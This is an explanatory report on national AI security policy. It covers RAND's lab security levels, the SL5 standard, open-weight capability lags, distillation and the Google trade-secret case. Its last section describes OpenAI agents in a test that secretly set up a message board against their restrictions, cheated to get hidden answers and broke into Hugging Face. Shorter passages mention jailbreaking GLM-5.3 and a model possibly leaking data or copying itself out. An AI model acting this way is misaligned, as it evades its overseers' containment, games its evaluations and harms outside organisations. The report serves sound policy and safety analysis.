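# How states try to keep AI development both secure and competitive across private labs, defence and public infrastructure

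## Why security and speed pull against each other

National policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two aims. Governments want companies on their territory to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which favours fast training, fast release and wide use. They also want to keep the technology away from spies and criminals, and to be sure that armies, hospitals and power companies can rely on it, which favours security controls, testing and restricted access. Many disputes over AI and national security in 2025 and 2026 arose where a government could not fully achieve both aims.

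### Who builds the models and who depends on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The best-known frontier labs are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the provider's own interface. States buy, test and regulate frontier models, but none has publicly trained its own.

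Training AI models takes data centres full of specialised chips. Some labs rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, while Google and xAI run much of their own. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

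A trained model is stored as files of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Labs also hold algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, some of which are recorded in code and documents and some of which are only in people's heads. Rivals can gain some of a model's ability without obtaining either through distillation, which means putting questions to the model and training their own on its answers.

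Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Open source is a stricter term, which also requires the training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as publishers of open-weight models, and four of those five are Chinese. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the benefits to users and the risks to everyone. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own machines, send no data to anybody, and rely on the model staying the same. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

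Frontier labs' buyers range from individuals to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The labs' models also affect critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and communications. Its operators use the models, but they also run software that someone else could use a model to attack. Even a small water company that has never bought an AI product is exposed to such attacks.

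The work is therefore split between the labs and the state. The labs own the models, choose when to release them and write the rules for using them. The state has intelligence agencies that know who is trying to break in, classified networks, the power to license and forbid, and a very large budget.

### Four tools of the state

Security standards set how well a lab must protect its model weights and insights. This is usually measured on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from defending against amateur attackers (SL1) to defending against the top operations of the most capable states (SL5). Higher levels slow research, because researchers run fewer experiments when they cannot freely copy weights or connect to outside software.

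A government that buys AI has the same leverage as any big customer. It can write conditions into a contract or drop the supplier. The supplier can also refuse those conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use.

Access controls determine who may use a model and when. They include pre-release testing, which in the United States is the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Access controls also let selected organisations, known as trusted partners, use a restricted model before or instead of the general public.

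Export controls require a government licence to send a technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals. The United States has used them mainly on advanced chips, and in June 2026 it applied them to two Anthropic models. Companies lose sales as a result, and the users who lose access include some allies.

All four tools work best on companies within a government's reach. Only the chip controls affect a Chinese lab that posts its weights on the internet. The remaining option is to ban domestic use of weights that are already free to download. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

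### One case in each direction

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the delay as a voluntary step towards principles he wants in law. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a lab in a close race, but the benefit is less clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Rival labs kept training, and Anthropic continued its own smaller-scale research.

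A safeguard can also keep a useful model from users. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders, so the general public and Anthropic's other customers could not use it. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

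GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in August 2026, illustrates the opposite danger. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so the comparison deserves some suspicion. Epoch AI's experiment does not have that conflict of interest. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing per version. A victim had only to load a web page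 for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

That was a controlled test, and restricting access to a model does not guarantee that it won't be misused. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI, which used Anthropic's own closed model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the campaign as a turning point. Anthropic could see the accounts and shut them down, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

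### A stolen lead is no lead

There is a good argument that security and speed conflict less than they seem to, because the benefit of developing a model quickly depends on how likely the lab is to keep rivals from stealing it. If a rival copies the weights on the day training ends, the lab has paid to develop a model that gives it no lead over that rival.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab is six months ahead of a rival and has an even chance of losing its model weights to that rival, which would erase the lead. Its expected lead is three months. If better security slows the lab by one month but cuts the chance of theft to one in ten, the expected lead rises to 4.5 months, so the lab is better off despite the delay. If the chance of theft was already one in ten, the same delay would not be worthwhile, because even perfect security would leave a lead of five months, while the lab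 already expected 5.4. Much of the argument about lab security is therefore about how likely theft is, and outsiders have little evidence on that.

Speed also supports security, because a lab with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a lab without such a lead faces a dilemma, because building too fast is reckless but holding back may simply put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

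Security measures can prevent theft, but they can't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. A discovery in cryptography at the end of 2026 showed how much this matters. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two labs had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs told the US government first, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. But any lab with a good enough model can look for the same flaws, and the two labs note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", so how long the secret lasts depends on how far behind the other labs are.

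### How long the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, which combines many tests and is run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and a lag of 177 days, or about six months.

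The gap looks larger in cyber ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026, which is based on a version of Epoch's capabilities index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model, scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

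The two estimates are closer than they seem, because both count up to the day of measurement, and the lag grows daily until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. GLM-5.3 was about four or five months behind the spring models when it came out in August, and the rest of Epoch's figure is time that has passed since then. The newest British result is consistent with these figures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the November weights matched a closed model from June at attacking three simulated networks, a lag of about five months. In July AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

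CAISI got a longer figure by asking a slightly different question: how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. In its CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, the answer was about eight months. The office borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

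p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, which put all the models on one scale. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then compared the models' release dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek's model, so its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

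DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months, compared with CAISI's eight. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the tests it reported, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some that are not public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too low. CAISI's estimate may now be too high, because it describes the spring, before GLM-5.3 and both of Moonshot's K3 models.

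A model's general score is also a poor guide to any one skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's count. But in a joint British and American test of cyber ability that July, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Four months later, K3.1 Pro had reached the level of the American frontier in June.

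These estimates all compare publicly available models. Labs on both sides may hold stronger ones, as Raschka notes, and a thief would presumably target those. The lag in open weights is best read as the time until an ability is free to everyone, and it is only a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

### What a few months can buy

When a closed model gains a dangerous skill, defenders have until an open model matches it to repair what they can. A lag of five months is long enough to find thousands of flaws, as the users of Mythos Preview showed, but far too short to replace the software of a national hospital system. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone has written and installed the repair. Even so, the lag is long enough that it still matters who has Anthropic's model, although Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks open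 models had come close enough by June to make that argument pointless.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch their own systems to safer cryptographic methods in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, which gives them less than seven months. An organisation that keeps to a schedule of several years is relying on no other lab finding the weaknesses in that time, although two labs have just found such weaknesses separately.

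A deliberate slowdown would use up the same few months of American lead, and Amodei and the forecasters disagree about how to respond. Amodei wants to slow the frontier but opposes a pause, because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could last, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Good security and tighter chip controls might extend the lead enough if a year or two of extra care is sufficient, but they will not if the work takes ten years.

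## The five security levels for AI labs

Whether a lab should accept a delay to improve security depends on who might try to steal from it. Defences that keep out a criminal gang may do little against a foreign intelligence service with a hundred specialists and a year to work. RAND's five levels therefore rate a lab by the strongest attacker it could probably withstand.

### Five classes of attacker

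RAND (2024) introduced the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier labs. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some need only a computer, such as attacking unpatched software. Others involve people or buildings, such as bribing an employee, placing a spy among the job applicants, tapping a cable or breaking in with guns. The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for five classes of attacker, assuming that the victim was a technology company with average defences.

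The classes of attackers depend on the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions. Each security level is the protection that would probably stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some of RAND's measures |
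|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats |
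| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store; no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A weight store with no link to any outside network; supervision of everyone who enters |

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also needs everything in the two rows above it. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some fail, because a state may know of flaws that the lab doesn't. Disloyal employees have far less money than a syndicate, but they already have access. RAND puts the two in the same class because defending against either costs about the same.

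A lab is only as secure as its weakest point. Excellent software security won't protect a model's weights if a spare copy sits on a badly protected server or an engineer takes bribes. Only states could realistically use eight of the 38 attack methods, so a company that has spent years defending against criminals may never have planned for those eight.

RAND claims less for SL5, the highest level, than for the other four. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach because parts of it did not yet exist.

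### What SL5 would mean for a data centre

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes what some of those parts would be. It is a preliminary version written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side includes about 100 people from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text, fills in its blanks and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue limits who may enter a facility without an escort, and the overlay specifies that only staff in the highest of five grades may do so. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore easily see what SL5 would add.

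The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly those involving buildings, hardware and staff. A lab can tighten its password rules in a week, but it can't easily shield the walls of a working data centre, and it can't add a security feature to a finished chip. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It chose those dates with automated research in mind. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and a lab may gain more from using a model that can do its research than from selling access to it.

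The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone is a private network with no connection to the internet. It can cover several sites, but every link between them needs two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", the only places where the protected models run. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware at the boundary caps how much data can leave per second.

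The building rules come from the American standard for rooms where officials handle their most secret intelligence. They ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allow windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks inside an enclave must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Spies can extract information from such emissions, and Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might alter them to send messages out.

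Chips are harder to secure because labs do not make most of their own. Weights should stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, where even the computer that controls the chip cannot read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement because part of their protection relies on a separate processor. The security claims for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. A lab that wants more secure chips in 2029 has to persuade the chipmaker while the design can still change.

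Several problems remain unsolved. Training data from outside may carry hidden attacks that nobody can reliably detect. A private company cannot search government files on its applicants, so its vetting may fail to catch a trained spy. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because enclaves cannot connect directly and any large transfer between them must travel on encrypted disks. One speculative suggestion is to carry the updates between sites once a day.

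The standard also rules out selling access to the model, because customers can't reach a network that has no outside connections. A lab that depends on subscriptions could put its best model there only if it was willing to forgo that income.

### Two terabytes or one sentence

The cap on outgoing data still slows theft after every other defence has failed. A file of S bytes takes 8S/B seconds to send over a connection that carries B bits a second. A frontier model's weights might plausibly fill two terabytes. Sending them out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, but about 185 days at one megabit a second.

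An intruder who fooled every guard and monitor would therefore still have to go unnoticed for six months. By then an open-weight model might well have matched the stolen one. Even if the thief compressed the file to a quarter of its size, at some loss of quality, the theft would still take 46 days.

A limit of one megabit per second still lets through roughly 20,000 English words each second, which is plenty for a team of researchers. A lab running thousands of AI agents would have to send less data out, for example by discarding the models' written reasoning before the answers leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the weights being far larger than the data that has to leave.

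That condition does not hold at all for algorithmic insights. A 100-character sentence crosses the same connection in less than a thousandth of a second, or someone can memorise it and leave the building. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 pointed out that a casual conversation at a party could have given away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

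Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results of that workshop and later interviews in July 2026. They list 44 ways to steal an insight, of which 38 also apply to weights. The other six include drawing an employee into conversation, learning from people who have left the company and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources, and they thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and talkative former staff.

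Insights are also harder to protect than weights because more people need them. Most employees who use a model never need to copy its weights, so a lab can give them an interface that only returns answers. But an engineer who applies a new training method has to understand it, so the lab has one more person who could disclose it, and often more slides and chat messages to protect.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their work requires. The study defines five levels of security for insights, which add to the levels for weights and are based on the same five classes of attacker. At the second level, a team avoids telling colleagues what they do not need to know. The third adds formal lists of who may know what and bans personal devices for research. At the fourth, staff would have to report certain relationships, accept limits on foreign travel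 and take compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice something odd. At the fifth, nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, all work would take place at approved sites, and some staff might live there.

The damage from a theft depends on what the thief takes and who the thief is. Stolen weights are useful immediately but become less useful as better models appear. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. According to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. A large Chinese lab that cannot buy enough advanced chips might therefore prefer a rival's methods to its weights, while a criminal gang would have little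 use for the methods.

### Evidence of theft and copying

The clearest public case of theft involved an employee. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

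A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the crime as "a calculated breach of trust". In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

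The seven theft counts stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

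The judge's description is uncomfortable for the labs, because Google has a better reputation for security than most companies, yet Ding, a disorganised employee, copied its files for a year. SL3 should stop an insider like him, who needed no help from a state. But Ding took no model weights, and the case doesn't show how often professionals succeed.

There is less public evidence of stolen weights. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of a leading model's weights, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both were leaks rather than break-ins. The lack of a known theft by a state is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

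In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, that is, using them to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional access restrictions. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

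These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and they measure how much the labs asked rather than how much their models learned. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, so the complaint is about distilling another company's model and using false accounts.

RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods, but the security levels are not much help against it. One SL3 measure limits how many questions a single account may ask, but Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Guards and shielded racks don't stop someone who opens an account and asks questions. A lab can check its customers more carefully, but only stopping sales of the model is sure to work.

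### Where the labs stand

The most specific public estimate of the labs' security levels comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a May talk by one of the two leaders of the SL5 Task Force. Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that nobody had stated it publicly. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and Thiergart leads a campaign for more security, but few outsiders talk to as many of the labs' security staff.

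The labs' written commitments from about that time support the same conclusion. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares two of them. Google DeepMind planned to protect a model at SL2 even if the model could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level would leave it exposed to criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. A lab may do more than it promises, so these documents describe only the minimum.

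Sella Nevo also led RAND's 2024 study, from which the SL5 Task Force took its goal, and co-wrote the study on insights. Much of what the public knows about lab security therefore comes from a small group of people who agree that labs should have more of it. None of their estimates is based on a published inspection. Even an inspection might not be conclusive, since RAND warns that experts can disagree about whether a real system meets a given level.

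Anthropic decided to delay its next big training run partly to improve its defences, which is indirect evidence that it was not satisfied with them.

Nevo gives two reasons why labs spend too little on security. A lab bears only part of the damage if somebody steals or tampers with its model, because most of the victims would be outside the lab. It also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily and they do not. Both reasons support a rule that binds every lab, though Nevo leaves open whether the government should require the higher levels, reward them or leave them voluntary.

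### What security costs in speed

The first two levels add little work, since they consist mostly of what a careful company does anyway. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at SL3, and at SL4 RAND expects much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience. The experts disagreed about how great these would have to be. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some also thought that limits on outgoing data would hardly interfere with normal use, while others thought they would ruin it.

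Thiergart does not think labs could simply copy the government's methods, because security clearances take too long and many engineers are not US citizens. Strict compartments would also slow research too much, and few engineers would move to a remote data centre in the desert. The standard reflects some of these worries by applying its slowest procedures only where the weights are. Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, but in the outer zone they can try unreviewed code on confined machines.

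Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 need not slow anyone down, because the country would be buying an option that it could use later. The proposal includes government-owned secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo is right about the preparation, since an empty shielded building doesn't delay research. But using the option would subject the lab to all the restrictions at once, probably when its lead mattered most.

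Anthropic's delay is one of the few that have been quantified, but the figures measure different things. The AI Futures Project estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. Anthropic itself could lose anywhere from a few days to the full six weeks or more against its competitors, depending on how much of the delay its other research makes up for.

The invented example from the previous section shows roughly when such a delay is worth it. A lab has a six-month lead, and better security cuts the chance of losing it to theft to one in ten. If the delay uses up six weeks of the lead, the lab expects to keep 4.5 × 0.9, or about four months. It comes out ahead only if the chance of theft was above roughly one in three without the added security. If the delay uses up three days instead, the threshold falls to about 12%. Nobody outside Anthropic can say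 which case is closer, and the company had two purposes, so the whole delay should not be attributed to security.

### If no lab can keep out a determined state

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL5, the top of the scale, was unattainable because no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Many past breaches support this view, including those of American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. If these experts are right, a lab that slows down to reach SL5 gains nothing by it. Other experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker.

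The best reply is that a state can get in, but security can limit how often. By RAND's definitions, a leading cyber power can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a lab can withstand a standard operation, the attacker has to use a top-priority one, which has up to a hundred times the budget, takes years of work instead of one, and needs people who are also wanted for operations against other targets. Thiergart similarly argues that the effort is worthwhile even if it has started late, because labs can at least make an attack far more expensive.

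Time gained this way matters a lot when the lead is only a few months. But an attacker who has spent three years getting in does not have to start again for the next model. Hidden intrusions by the most capable groups usually last for years before anyone finds them. The cap on outgoing data is more useful here than stronger perimeter defences, because the attacker has to repeat the slow transfer for every new model.

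RAND's cost figures may also be out of date. RAND warned in 2024 that a state spends less per operation than the budget suggests, because it reuses existing tools. AI is now lowering costs for everyone else. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which is the entire budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. Those attacks used flaws that already had a fix, so they are less advanced than a state's rarest tools, but a lab that was safe from criminals in 2024 cannot assume that it still is.

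The upper levels are meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart argues that they would matter even if China caught up, because evenly matched rivals have more reason to sabotage each other, and damage to a training run at the wrong moment could decide the race. The standard also treats the lab's own model as a possible threat that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the lab. Many of the same defences would apply, but the first version contains no measures specifically for this threat.

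## The Hugging Face break-in and how security rules could be enforced

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. The agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to break in. The first SL5 standard leaves the threat from a lab's own models for later. RAND's levels deal with attacks on a lab, but this attack began inside one and hit a service that many other organisations use.

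### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. In many of these experiments, the agents were not allowed to contact one another or use the internet. Some found ways to do both, and a team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know that the agents had improvised a message board. Their staff fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again.

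Each of the test's 898 tasks required an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among them. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some searched outside services for solutions. Most had already obtained the hidden answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to check their method as well. OpenAI's version did not, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

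OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). California later put the number that attacked Hugging Face at about 700, over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). These agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

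KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI started an investigation on July 19, and the company admitted its part two days later. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in that statement, and in August called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

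OpenAI accepted slower development in exchange for better security only after the break-in. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs and used more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. It also accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

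### Why a standard against theft was not enough

The harm did not depend on anyone stealing model weights. A lab could keep its weights on well-guarded servers, vet its staff and pass an outside security review, as the lower RAND levels require, and still fail to notice what its agents were doing during a test. SL5 would have helped more, because even its outer zone has no internet connection, but no lab is close to meeting it.

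A containment standard would need different rules. Labs would have to separate dangerous tests from every outside network, monitor the agents and stop a test when something looks wrong. They would also need to pass on warnings, because a clue OpenAI had in May did not reach the people who needed it in July.

Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's findings support this view. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems they should have left alone increasingly often, and the training process rewarded them for it. A containment rule that covered only the final test would miss the stage at which the model learned this behaviour.

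Hugging Face and its customers bore much of the damage, although they had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Nevo gives this kind of harm to outsiders as one reason labs spend too little on security. The reason applies even more strongly here, because a lab whose weights are stolen at least suffers a loss itself. The argument for making labs meet a standard is therefore stronger for containment than for preventing theft.

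### Inspectors and certificates

Other dangerous industries have faced a similar problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven American security regimes, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. Federal agencies or industry bodies had set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. The study found that a regime needs an organisation with the authority and expertise to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

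The rules for the three industries differ greatly in strictness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a power plant must be able to repel, much as RAND's levels do for labs. It stages mock attacks to test the guards, and it can fine an operator or suspend its licence. Hospitals may adapt the federal rules on protecting patient data to their size, and investigators often arrive only after a complaint or a breach. The Department of Homeland Security inspected high-risk chemical plants until Congress let its authority to do so expire in 2023.

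Mitch and colleagues outline four approaches for AI. The last two columns of the table give their own judgements, not measurements.

| Approach | Who would run it | How it would check | Penalties | Security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspections, audits, attempted break-ins by government testers, whistleblower reports | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations | High | Heavy |
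| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which buys for the government | Outside audits, regular scans, incident reports | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | A body of companies and other interested groups | Outside audits, regular scans, incident reports | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Labs and agencies together | No formal check | None | Low | Light |

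The study suggests that mandatory standards may be justified if policymakers think frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if they are less worried. Nevo also advised on this study, so it is not a fully independent second opinion on lab security.

Strict rules could hurt small labs, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, because a security team or an annual audit costs a small company a larger share of its budget. The usual answer is to base requirements on risk and size. That should work reasonably well for frontier models, since a company that can pay for the computing to train one can usually pay for an audit. It works less well if the rules also cover small companies that only modify other people's models.

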